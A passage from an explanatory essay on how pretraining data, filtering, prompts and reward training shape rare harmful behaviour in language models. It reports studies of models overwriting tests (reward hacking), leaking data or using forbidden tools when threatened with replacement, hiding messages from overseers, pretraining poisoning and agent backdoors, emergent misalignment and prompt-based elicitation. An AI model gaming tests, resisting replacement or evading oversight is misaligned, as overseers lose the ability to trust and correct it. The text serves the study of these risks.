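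The documents and later training can reinforce each other when they agree. *Model Spec Midtraining*, by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), describes training a model on documents that explain its rules and the reasons for them, then fine-tuning it on conversations that obey those rules. In the test, the model managed a company's email, learned that it might be replaced, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The rate of misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% in one 32-billion-parameter model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone reduced the rate nearly as much. However, the second model did about as well without the documents when it was fine-tuned on enough data that included written reasoning.

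Descriptions can also have the opposite of their intended effect. Earlier research found that models which learn to reward hack often become misaligned in other ways, and that a prompt telling the model that hacking is acceptable during training can prevent this. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether documents could have the same effect as the prompt. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which had already been post-trained, on about 200 million tokens of text that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then described reward hacking favourably, even when challenged. They next trained it with reinforcement learning on coding problems with incorrect tests, where cheating was the way to pass.

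The documents made the model learn to cheat faster, as one would expect, but they also left it more misaligned in other respects. Its average score across ten measures of misalignment (from 0 to 1) ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 between runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. Jose and Stastny think the documents strengthened an existing association between reward hacking and misalignment, even though the documents presented the two as separate. If so, counting the texts that approve or disapprove of a behaviour may not be enough to predict even the direction of their effect on a model.

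### How much text, and when

The timing of the text can matter more than the amount. Tice and colleagues trained another model on the same misalignment documents during midtraining only, which reduced the synthetic text from 5.5 billion tokens to 500 million. This model made misaligned choices on 67% of matched questions, compared with 51% for the model trained on the documents throughout. On unmatched questions, the shares were 60% and 40%. After post-training, the midtraining-only model still made misaligned choices on 42% of matched questions, twice the share for the model trained on the documents throughout and higher than the 34% for the unfiltered model.

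Both models were trained on the same synthetic text in midtraining, so the difference can't be due to recent text having more influence. The additional 5 billion tokens of misalignment text earlier in pretraining seem to have made the model behave better. Tice and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. They trained one model per condition, so some of the difference may be due to chance. But a model trained on the documents in a short extra stage after midtraining gave similar results (74% before post-training and 43% after).

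More text also brought diminishing returns in other experiments. Hu and colleagues found that most of the change in reward hacking came within the first 59 million tokens of training on their documents, although training continued for several times as long. Baines and colleagues varied the amount of text in their documents from 1 million to 1 billion tokens and found that even large changes affected behaviour less than the mix of examples in later fine-tuning did.

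Making a behaviour more common in the data therefore usually makes a base model more likely to show it, but the effect is not proportional to the amount of text. It ranged from no change on the unmatched questions to a more than fourfold increase in overwritten tests. Removing the text can leave much of the behaviour in place. Post-training can also reverse which of two models behaves worse, so a developer who compares two corpora may predict this correctly for the base models and still be wrong about the finished ones.

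## Is a rare output one the model cannot produce, or one it is unlikely to produce?

In the reward-hacking experiments, baseline Haiku overwrote the tests in 0.02% of cases, so it could do this but seldom did. A model too weak to write working code would also have had a rate near zero, but because it lacked the ability. The difference matters because a new prompt or a longer deployment can bring out behaviour that a model seldom produces, but not behaviour it is incapable of, unless someone supplies the missing capability.

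### Capability and propensity

A model has the capability for a behaviour if it can produce it with some prompt, enough samples or modest further training. Its propensity is how likely it is to produce the behaviour in a stated range of situations. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) treats both as dispositions, like the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even if nobody drops it, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. Measuring fragility means applying different forces and recording which ones break the glass.

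For an AI system, they write the probability of a behaviour v as p(v | π, θ), where π stands for features of the situation and θ for properties of the system. The evaluator keeps the system fixed and varies the situation. Some features make a task harder, such as the number of digits in a sum or the number of steps in a cyberattack. A capability is a disposition that varies with these demands. Other features change the system's incentives, such as whether the prompt presents an action as justified or whether anyone seems to be watching. A propensity is a disposition that varies with these incentives. A single percentage is therefore one point on a curve, or an average over part of it.

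Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a mature theory of which features matter for language models. A model may also never show dangerous behaviours in any test that is ethical to run, so they suggest extrapolating from harmless tasks with a similar structure, much as engineers estimate a material's strength without breaking it. It is hard to know, however, whether the harmless task has the same structure.

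Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the distinction as a measurement model. For capability they use a standard curve from educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a sets how steep the curve is. The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, and more ability always raises it. A propensity can be too strong as well as too weak, so the formula for propensities multiplies a rising curve by a falling one and rescales the result to peak at 1. Success is then likely only when the propensity falls within a band.

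One of their examples offers a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The 50% chance of $30 has the highest expected value, at $15. A reckless model chooses the 1% chance of $500, and an overcautious one chooses the certain $10. On their scale of risk aversion, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With a steepness of 1, their formula gives a model at −1 a 100% chance of success, a model at 1 a little over 50%, and a model at 3 about 4%. As the upper limit of the band goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the capability curve.

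Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other on four propensities, including risk aversion. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on other tasks, and combining propensity with capability gave better predictions than either alone. Success here means a correct answer, so these predictions do not estimate the rate of harmful outputs. But the same reasoning applies to an agent that clears disks. It may know exactly the same commands whether it is so reluctant to delete files that the disk stays full or so willing that it deletes someone's work.

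Measurements of capability and propensity both depend on the conditions. A model that cannot answer from memory may answer after a web search, and one that fails on its first attempt may succeed within a hundred. A language model also gives every string some probability when decoding removes no tokens. Even a model that chose uniformly at random among 50,000 tokens would write a particular 20-token instruction about once in 10⁹⁴ attempts. Nobody would call that a capability, so an evaluator has to decide how many attempts count before saying that a model cannot produce an output. Measured propensity depends on the mix of situations, and Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise evaluations that reduce this mix to a single score.

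### When a test finds nothing

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a particular prompt in 1 of every 1,000 samples. The chance that 100 samples contain no harmful answer is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. For a model that cannot give the harmful answer, the chance is 100%. Finding no harmful answer in 100 samples is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely with the incapable model as with the capable one, so it is almost no help in telling them apart.

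The capable model has a 99.995% chance of giving the harmful answer at least once in 10,000 samples. Finding no harmful answers would therefore be strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000. It would be very weak evidence against a rate of 1 in a million, since a model with that rate has a 99% chance of giving no harmful answers in 10,000 samples. More samples from one prompt also provide no direct evidence about other prompts.

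The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, encountered this problem. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) studied models that act against human wishes without being told to, for instance by hiding a message from a company's chief executive. Their first tests typically found no cases, so they revised the scenarios until the behaviour appeared, although some models still never showed it in some scenarios.

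Any of these models can leave a message out of a list, so the zeros must have reflected propensity. For a harm that requires expert knowledge, a zero could mean either that the model lacks the knowledge or that it is unlikely to use it. An evaluator can reduce this ambiguity by testing the knowledge separately, or by giving the model the means to cause harm in a simulation and watching whether it uses them.

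### Removing the knowledge

Filtering pretraining data can make an output rare by limiting what the model can do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text about dual-use biology, meaning research that can serve medicine but might also help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Their stronger filter removed documents containing at least two of these terms, which were about 8% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9% in a shorter final stage of higher-quality text. A weaker filter removed fewer documents from the final stage, because a trained classifier restored those that looked harmless.

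The test questions covered laboratory techniques and biological processes that experts had selected as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. The filtered models did no better than chance on a fill-in-the-blank version, and their performance on unrelated subjects did not fall.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best existing post-training safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the post-training safeguards.

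The protection failed when the prompt contained the information. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard to answer alone but very easy with the abstract of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it detects the topic prevented this, but no defence worked when the models were both given the text and trained further. The filtered model therefore lacks the capability only when it has to work from memory, which is a serious limitation of filtering for agents that search the web.

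Anyone equipped to run a hundred training steps can easily run 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding suitable text may be the greater obstacle, since the collection they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their models were small, had no instruction training and answered only questions about proxy knowledge, so the result may not hold for the largest models. A more capable model might also infer more of the missing material from the biology left in its training data.

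Filtering works less well on propensities than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had pretrained on data filtered for harmful content, and found that they did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered models. They suggest this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be abusive or to attempt a harmful request. Results from Tice and colleagues fit this explanation. After they removed nearly all discussion of AI from the pretraining data, the base model still made more than half as many misaligned choices as one trained on unfiltered data.

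### Lowering the likelihood

Refusal training mainly makes a model less likely to use what it knows, and modest further training can undo it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that a suitable prompt can undo it too. They summarise their result as applying to any behaviour the model has a positive probability of showing, but their theorem requires more than a positive probability.

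They assume that every sentence has a score for the behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and write the model's distribution over text as a mixture:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. The components might correspond to different sources of training text, such as abusive forums and polite ones. A prompt changes their weights according to Bayes' rule:

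odds of P₋ after the prompt = α/(1 − α) × P₋(prompt)/P₊(prompt)

If the prompt is much more probable under the bad component than under the other, the odds of the bad component rise. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two components remain distinguishable, so that each sentence typical of the bad component raises the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities by at least β on average. After n such sentences, the odds have grown by a factor of about e^(βn), which eventually outweighs any fixed α, however small.

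The theorem states that some prompt of this many sentences is enough:

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

After that prompt, the model's average score is below γ + ε, where γ is a negative number that the bad component's average score never exceeds. If α is 1 in a million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of 3.5 sentences. Making α a thousand times smaller adds only ln(1,000)/5, or about 1.4 sentences. So if α reflects how much of the corpus came from badly behaved sources, the rarity of that text offers very little protection against a determined user.

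For two behaviours in Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. They could not extract the components from a real model, so they used a separately trained model in place of the bad component. Their estimate of β was about five times as large for a model trained on human preferences as for a base model, so they conjectured that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, and therefore easier to elicit.

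The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the bad component stays bad after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the good one. This would not hold for a model whose harmful sentences were like typing errors, each occurring with a chance of 1 in a million regardless of what came before. The behaviour would have a positive probability, but no prompt would make it more likely. The model could still be split into two components on paper, but it would have no persistently bad component for a prompt to bring out. Wolf and colleagues cite evidence that models represent distinct personas, which makes their assumption plausible for abusive or deceptive styles, but it is less obviously right for isolated slips.

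The theorem also assumes that the model's parameters are fixed and that users can influence it only through text. It does not cover a separate filter on the model's answers or a method that alters its activations while it runs. Wolf and colleagues add that the scores apply to single sentences, that real behaviour is often harder to score, and that a limit on prompt length could in theory act as a safeguard. They prove that a suitable prompt exists, but they do not show how often ordinary users would write one. Such a prompt also would not give a model knowledge it lacks. If it brought out the bad component of a filtered model, the model might readily answer a question about a pathogen, but the answer could still be wrong.

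### How circumstances change propensity

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) separated propensity from capability by giving models simulated tools that did the difficult work. Each of the 979 scenarios had a safe tool, which always returned an error, and a forbidden tool that would complete the same task. The instructions named the forbidden tool and explained the harm it would cause. The scenarios covered cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, in which an AI system copies itself or acquires resources.

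The researchers then sent the model up to 12 increasingly urgent messages, for example about a deadline, a financial loss or the model's possible replacement. The forbidden tool had a dangerous-sounding name in one version and a harmless-sounding name in another, but its function and the warnings stayed the same. The table gives the share of scenarios in which a model used the forbidden tool at least once.

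| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all 12 models tested | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash looked about as safe as Claude Sonnet 4 without pressure and far less safe under pressure. When the researchers asked, the models recognised in more than 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the tool, so ignorance of the rules was not the cause. Their scores correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with a common measure of general ability, although 12 models are too few to be sure.

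The increase under pressure overstates the effect of the messages, because they also gave the model more chances to fail. A model had one round of up to 12 turns without pressure, and up to 13 such rounds with it. If GPT-4o had an independent 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool in each round, it would use it in about 47% of scenarios, almost exactly the observed share. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the same calculation gives 39%, half the observed share. Real rounds are not independent, and over 90% of GPT-4o's forbidden choices came immediately after a new message, so the messages probably had some effect, but the experiment cannot cleanly separate it from the effect of repetition.

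The comparison of tool names does not have this problem, because the model had the same number of rounds in both versions. Giving tools harmless names raised o4-mini's rate almost fourfold. In one scenario, a tool for forcing "privilege escalation" to read system logs became a tool for enabling "direct log access". The rate changed although the training data did not, as also happened when researchers added comments to Codex's prompts.

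These percentages come from tests in which the safe tool never worked, so a model had to either leave the task unfinished or break a rule. They do not describe ordinary use, where the approved method usually succeeds and a model seldom faces that choice. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may score differently.

Järviniemi and colleagues focused on what changes the rate of misbehaviour, because the rate itself depends heavily on how researchers build a test. They varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces and collected 628,653 samples from 23 models. In one workplace, an assistant could fail to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. In another, a spam filter could hide a security alert about AI. Six of the features, such as a threat to replace the model, were strategic, meaning they affected whether the model had something to gain from misbehaving.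 The other six included general instructions, irrelevant filler text and the date.

They measured effects as changes in odds, because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than one from 50% to 54%. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2% and a rate of 33% to 50%. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between that goal and what people wanted, telling it to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and telling it to act more or less independently. Where a stated goal or a conflict had a clear effect, it increased misbehaviour in 92% of cases. Overall, the strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour.

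Whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything had only a small effect. Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models respond more to prominent features of a story than to the consequences of their actions, though the consequences were often less prominent in the stories than the conflicts.

In their statistical model, the effects of changes in circumstances on the odds of a behaviour multiply. If four changes each double the odds of a behaviour that starts at 1 in 10,000, together they raise the odds sixteenfold, to about 1 in 625. A test that included none of those changes would miss this increase.

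The researchers chose scenarios that produced misbehaviour, and some models, especially recent Claude models, remarked that they might be in a test. Many of the actions were also fairly mild. In the chip-purchase scenario, Claude models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending the email, which may have been reasonable. The study is therefore better evidence that circumstances change a model's propensity to misbehave than of how often models misbehave in practice.

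### Which kind of rarity the corpus can explain

A very low count in the corpus can limit a model's ability to produce a harmful output that requires precise facts. Models often fail to learn facts that appear fewer than some threshold number of times, and the filtered biology models show that removing enough text on a subject can leave a lasting gap in a model's knowledge. But the relevant count includes every text from which the model could learn or infer the facts, including ordinary scientific papers, so it may be much higher than the number of documents that openly discuss weapons.

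Many harmful actions require no rare knowledge. Almost any coding agent can write a deletion command, and almost any chatbot can lie or leave out an important message, so a low count for these actions does not suggest that a model is unable to perform them. Corpus text may still influence how likely the action is in a given situation, as the experiments with added documents showed, but the rate also depends on the instructions, the tools and what has just gone wrong.

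Other harms require a model both to have certain knowledge and to attempt the task. To help with a cyberattack, for example, it must understand the target system. If the pretraining data contains almost nothing about that system, the model may be unable to help from memory, even if it tries. Once it can read the system's manual, that limit may disappear, and how often it helps then depends on how likely it is to try.

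## What does post-training do to the probabilities learned in pretraining?

Post-training starts from the base model's probabilities and changes them, so it partly determines how likely a model is to attempt a harmful task. When developers train a model with rewards, they usually penalise it for moving far from its starting probabilities. In theory, an output that was rare before this training therefore needs a higher reward to be common afterwards than one that was already common. But an output's odds grow exponentially with its reward, so a small error in the reward can make even a very rare output common.

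### Reward training with a penalty for change

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and from these comparisons developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. The reward model scores each answer, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly.

For a fixed prompt, p(x) is the probability that the model gave to an output x before post-training, and q(x) is the probability it gives afterwards. If reward were the only goal, the best q would put all its probability on the output with the highest reward, regardless of p. Even an output that had a probability of 1 in a billion before post-training would become the only output if it had the highest reward. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this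 concentration on one output "distribution collapse" and point out that it would occur even if the rewards captured human preferences perfectly.

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the old model. Developers then maximise

sum over outputs of q(x) × r(x) − β × KL(q, p)

Here r(x) is the reward, KL(q, p) measures how far the new probabilities are from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Writing out the divergence and collecting terms turns this into

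−β × sum over outputs of q(x) × ln( q(x) / (p(x) × e^(r(x)/β)) )

The products p(x) × e^(r(x)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their total, Z, gives a proper set of probabilities:

q*(x) = p(x) × e^(r(x)/β) / Z

In terms of q*, the quantity to maximise is β ln Z − β × KL(q, q*). The first part doesn't depend on q. The divergence in the second part is never negative and is zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the best possible result. The new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(reward/β). For two outputs A and B, Z cancels out:

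new odds of A against B = old odds × e^((reward of A − reward of B)/β)

DPO is based on the same formula but doesn't use a separate reward model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the result for agents, where x is a whole run rather than a single answer.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which Wolf and colleagues used to describe the effect of a prompt. The old probability is the prior, the factor e^(r(x)/β) is the evidence, and the new probability is the posterior. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe this training as updating the base model on evidence about what people want, not as searching for one best answer. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), the penalty determines how much the evidence counts, and a strong penalty keeps the update modest. If the evidence favours neither of two outputs, their odds relative to each other stay the same as in the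 base model.

An absolute ban is a limiting case. Korbak and colleagues explain that one could stop a model from ever cursing by setting the probability of every output that contains a curse to zero and scaling up the rest. The remaining outputs would keep the same probabilities relative to one another. A filter that discards any output with a curse and samples again has this effect if it recognises every curse.

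### A behaviour at 1 in 10,000

Suppose β is 0.1 and a base model answers a certain prompt harmfully 1 time in 10,000. If the harmful answer's reward is 2 units lower than the harmless one's, training multiplies the odds of the harmful answer by e^(−20), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The new rate is about 2 in 10 trillion. At a billion such prompts a day, the harmful answer would appear about once in 13 years.

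Now suppose that in another context the reward model wrongly scores the harmful answer 0.5 units above the harmless one. The odds of the harmful answer rise by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, and its rate becomes about 1.5%. The table gives the rates for other differences in reward, and for a behaviour that was initially a hundred times rarer.

| Reward of the harmful answer, compared with the harmless one | New rate if the old rate was 1 in 10,000 | New rate if the old rate was 1 in a million |
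|---|---|---|
| 2 units lower | 2 in 10 trillion | 2 in 1,000 trillion |
| Equal | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 0.5 higher | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 1 higher | 69% | 2.2% |
| 1.5 higher | 99.7% | 77% |

Rarity helps, but only logarithmically. At this value of β, making a behaviour ten times rarer in the base model offsets an error of only 0.23 units. A behaviour that starts at 1 in 10,000 reaches 50% with an advantage of 0.92 units, and one that starts at 1 in a billion reaches it with 2.07.

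A reward model could plausibly make errors of this size. In the usual method, the difference between two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers one to the other. A difference of 0.5 in favour of the harmful answer is therefore a predicted 62% chance that a person would choose it, which is not far above chance. Korbak and colleagues cite two studies in which annotators agreed with each other on 68% and 72% of comparisons, and note that language models can exploit mistakes in a reward model.

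Averages can hide such an error. Suppose the reward model makes this mistake in 1 context out of 1,000 and correctly puts the harmful answer 2 units lower in the others. The average rate of harmful answers falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 68,000, so the model seems almost seven times safer after training. But in the contexts with the mistake, the harmful answer is nearly 150 times as common as before, and these contexts account for practically all the remaining harmful answers.

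A stronger penalty reduces the damage from mistakes but also weakens the training. With β at 1, the mistaken 0.5 units would raise the odds by only 65%, but a correct deduction of 2 units would divide them by about 7 instead of 500 million.

### Why real training only approximates the formula

Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways this training can go wrong. The rewards may not capture what people want, as in the example above, or training may fail to reach the distribution that the formula describes. The model may not even be able to represent that distribution.

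Reinforcement learning struggles to suppress very rare behaviours because it gives feedback only on answers that the model writes. In a million samples, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about 100 times, so training can penalise it. A behaviour with a probability of 1 in a billion has only a 0.1% chance of appearing at all. A behaviour that training suppresses eventually becomes too rare to appear in the samples, and direct feedback on it stops. It then becomes rarer only if the model generalises from other outputs that received low rewards, so the rate of 2 in 10 trillion is a theoretical target rather than a forecast.

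The KL penalty may matter less in practice than in theory. *Conditioning Predictive Models* reports that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance, and that PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, already limits how far the model moves at each step. If training stops early, the model hasn't reached the optimum that the formula describes, and the formula doesn't show how far it got.

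The formula also treats each prompt separately, whereas a real model uses the same parameters for every prompt. Rewarding answers to one kind of request can therefore improve or worsen answers to another.

### Planted behaviours that persist

Post-training may leave a behaviour in place if it never covers the context in which the behaviour occurs. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* by planting text in the pretraining data of models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters. They had four aims: to make a model useless on demand (denial of service), change its stated beliefs, make it comply with harmful requests, and make it reveal its prompt. They then trained the models with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, as a developer would to make a helpful and harmless chatbot.

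Three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after post-training when the planted text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. Denial of service persisted at 0.001%, or one part in 100,000. Post-training may have weakened the planted behaviours, since a measurable effect can be small. But we can't assume that ordinary safety training will remove whatever a model learned from a small share of its pretraining data.

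The Bayesian reading suggests why. If a planted behaviour depends on a rare trigger phrase, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, post-training examples are unlikely to contain that phrase. Examples without it provide no evidence against the behaviour in the one context where it is likely. The same could be true of a naturally occurring behaviour tied to an unusual situation, though such a situation is less distinct than a trigger phrase, so training on similar situations may carry over to it.

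These experiments measured text from chatbots. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether text planted in pretraining data can also lead a deployed agent to take a harmful action after all its later training. It distinguishes these attacks from attacks on post-training data, which require access to a developer's later training stages. Anyone who can put text on the web can attempt to poison pretraining data.

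### Resistance to alignment

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) proposes a more general reason why the effects of pretraining persist, which it calls elasticity. It treats a model as a compressed copy of its training data, since a model that predicts a text well can store it in fewer bits. The larger a dataset is, the less further training changes how well the model compresses it. Pretraining uses far more text than post-training, so the model loses what it learned from the alignment data sooner than what it learned in pretraining. In the paper's experiments, the effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

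The theory relies on an assumption about how probability is distributed in a dataset, which the paper describes as its main theoretical limitation. Because of cost, the experiments also didn't follow models through all of pretraining and alignment. Still, the result is consistent with how easily modest further training undoes refusals.

Because of elasticity, the base model's rates still matter after safety training has lowered them. Suppose that a base model does something harmful 1 time in 100 and that safety training cuts this to 1 in 100,000. If a customer's harmless fine-tuning then pulls the model back towards its pretraining distribution, the rate could rise by as much as a thousandfold. If the base rate was already 1 in 100,000, a return to it would not raise the rate above that. Rarity in the base model is therefore some protection against accidentally undoing safety training. It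 is much weaker protection against someone who deliberately trains the model on harmful examples, because that person is trying to exceed the base rate.

### Amplification of one pattern over another

Reward training can make a pattern from pretraining much more common, even if the reward is unrelated to it. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with small models pretrained from scratch on mathematical text and up to three collections of worked solutions. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are short programs in distinguishable styles, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in ordinary language. These differences made it possible to count how often a model wrote in each collection's format.

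They then trained the models with PPO on school mathematics problems. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of format. A model with 150 million parameters, pretrained on all three collections, soon wrote almost only TinyGSM-style programs. The change came within the first pass over the problems, at the same time as the largest gain in accuracy.

Reinforcement learning sometimes made a less common format dominant. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of TinyGSM, but reinforcement learning soon led it to write mostly in the TinyGSM style. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in the pretraining data. The new base model had a similar mix, but reinforcement learning shifted it to the OpenMathInstruct1 style instead, even though its TinyGSM solutions were initially more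 accurate. Its overall accuracy fell during the shift.

Model size also affected which format a model settled on. A model with a billion parameters, pretrained on the same three collections as the first one, settled on ordinary language, which had been its rarest format. In most runs, the model settled on the format in which the base model was most accurate, but this larger model was an exception to this pattern too.

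| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and four copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | 62% OpenMathInstruct1, 28% TinyGSM | Mostly TinyGSM |
| 150 million parameters, TinyGSM and eight copies of OpenMathInstruct1 | Similar mix | Almost all OpenMathInstruct1 |
| 1 billion parameters, all three collections | Ordinary language rarest | Mostly ordinary language |

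The formula doesn't fully explain these results. Two correct solutions to the same problem earn the same reward, so training shouldn't change their odds relative to each other, whatever their formats. A format could disappear only if it almost never gave the right answer. In the experiments, a pattern that had an early advantage apparently took over, and it wasn't always the better one. A penalty ten times stronger preserved some solutions in ordinary language, while removing the penalty made little difference to performance. Another reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, also led the models to favour one format. A third method, which repeatedly fine-tunes the original base model on its own correct answers, shifted the formats only mildly.

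The formats were harmless and the models very small, so the experiment doesn't establish how often reinforcement learning amplifies harmful patterns. But it does show that measuring only the base model can be misleading. The two models that differed only in their amount of OpenMathInstruct1 wrote the formats at similar rates after pretraining but ended at opposite extremes after reinforcement learning. A low initial rate doesn't guarantee that a pattern will fade either, since the billion-parameter model ended up with the format it had used least. In the experiments with toxic text and with stories of misaligned AI, post-training could also reverse which of two models behaved worse.

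### Words that the corpus would not predict

Post-training can also give a model habits it did not learn in pretraining. After ChatGPT became popular, words such as "delve" and "intricate" became conspicuous in scientific writing produced with AI. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward considered several explanations. The words could be common in the pretraining data, even though they are uncommon in abstracts written by people, or they could come from the fine-tuning examples or the preferences of the people who rate answers.

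*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) reports that Juzek and Ward found no evidence that the raw training data, the model's architecture or the decoding method was responsible. Their comparisons of models were consistent with a role for RLHF but did not settle the question. Outside researchers can seldom settle it because the reward model and most of the training data are private.

OpenAI investigated an odd verbal habit in its own models. According to *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors. When the habit grew again with GPT-5.4, the company found that it was concentrated in answers to users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality. These answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". The word was therefore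 almost 80 times as common per response with this personality as without it.

OpenAI then compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to favour the outputs that mentioned these creatures, which nobody had intended. Under the formula, even a small reward advantage might be enough to make them more common. At a β of 0.1, an advantage of 0.1 units makes a rare word about 2.7 times as common, which is roughly the increase that OpenAI measured after GPT-5.1. The company's actual settings aren't public, so this example only illustrates the scale.

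The habit also spread to answers that had not been rewarded for it. During training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI describes a loop in which reinforcement learning makes a word more common, the model's outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next round of training strengthens the habit. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and that model used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, although OpenAI never offered GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality.

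This is OpenAI's own account, but it is more direct evidence than a comparison of finished models, because OpenAI could examine the rewards and track the words through training. The increase was concentrated in one personality, which also counts against the explanation that people on the web had begun to write more about goblins. A count of goblins in the pretraining corpus would not have predicted the increase. A harmful habit could spread in the same way if some reward slightly favoured it, and developers might be slower to notice a habit less conspicuous than mentioning goblins.

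### Narrow training and broad misconduct

This kind of spread can also happen without rewards. In 2025, Betley and others fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant responded to coding requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. Betley and others named the effect emergent misalignment.

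In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same code but did not become broadly misaligned. It had therefore been generalising from something about the assistant's apparent intentions rather than from the insecure code itself. Later in 2025, Turner, Soligo and others also produced broad misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time.

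Marks and colleagues explain such results by the range of characters that a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Examples of an assistant secretly sabotaging its users are evidence that the assistant is a malicious character, and a malicious character also says other malicious things. In the mixture described by Wolf and colleagues, if the malicious character starts with a weight of 1 in a million and each training example is ten times as probable coming from that character as from an honest one, an ideal Bayesian learner would need only six examples to consider the two equally likely. Fine-tuning is not an ideal Bayesian update, and Betley and colleagues used thousands of examples, but the calculation helps explain how such a small amount of training can overcome a very low starting rate.

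If this explanation is right, the corpus still matters because the model learned the malicious character from it, but the character's frequency in the corpus doesn't determine how often it appears after fine-tuning. The test questions were chosen to reveal the effect, so 20% is not the rate an ordinary user would encounter. Training against misconduct is also very different from training on insecure code. However, examples or rewards with unrecognised flaws could have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

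### Current agents

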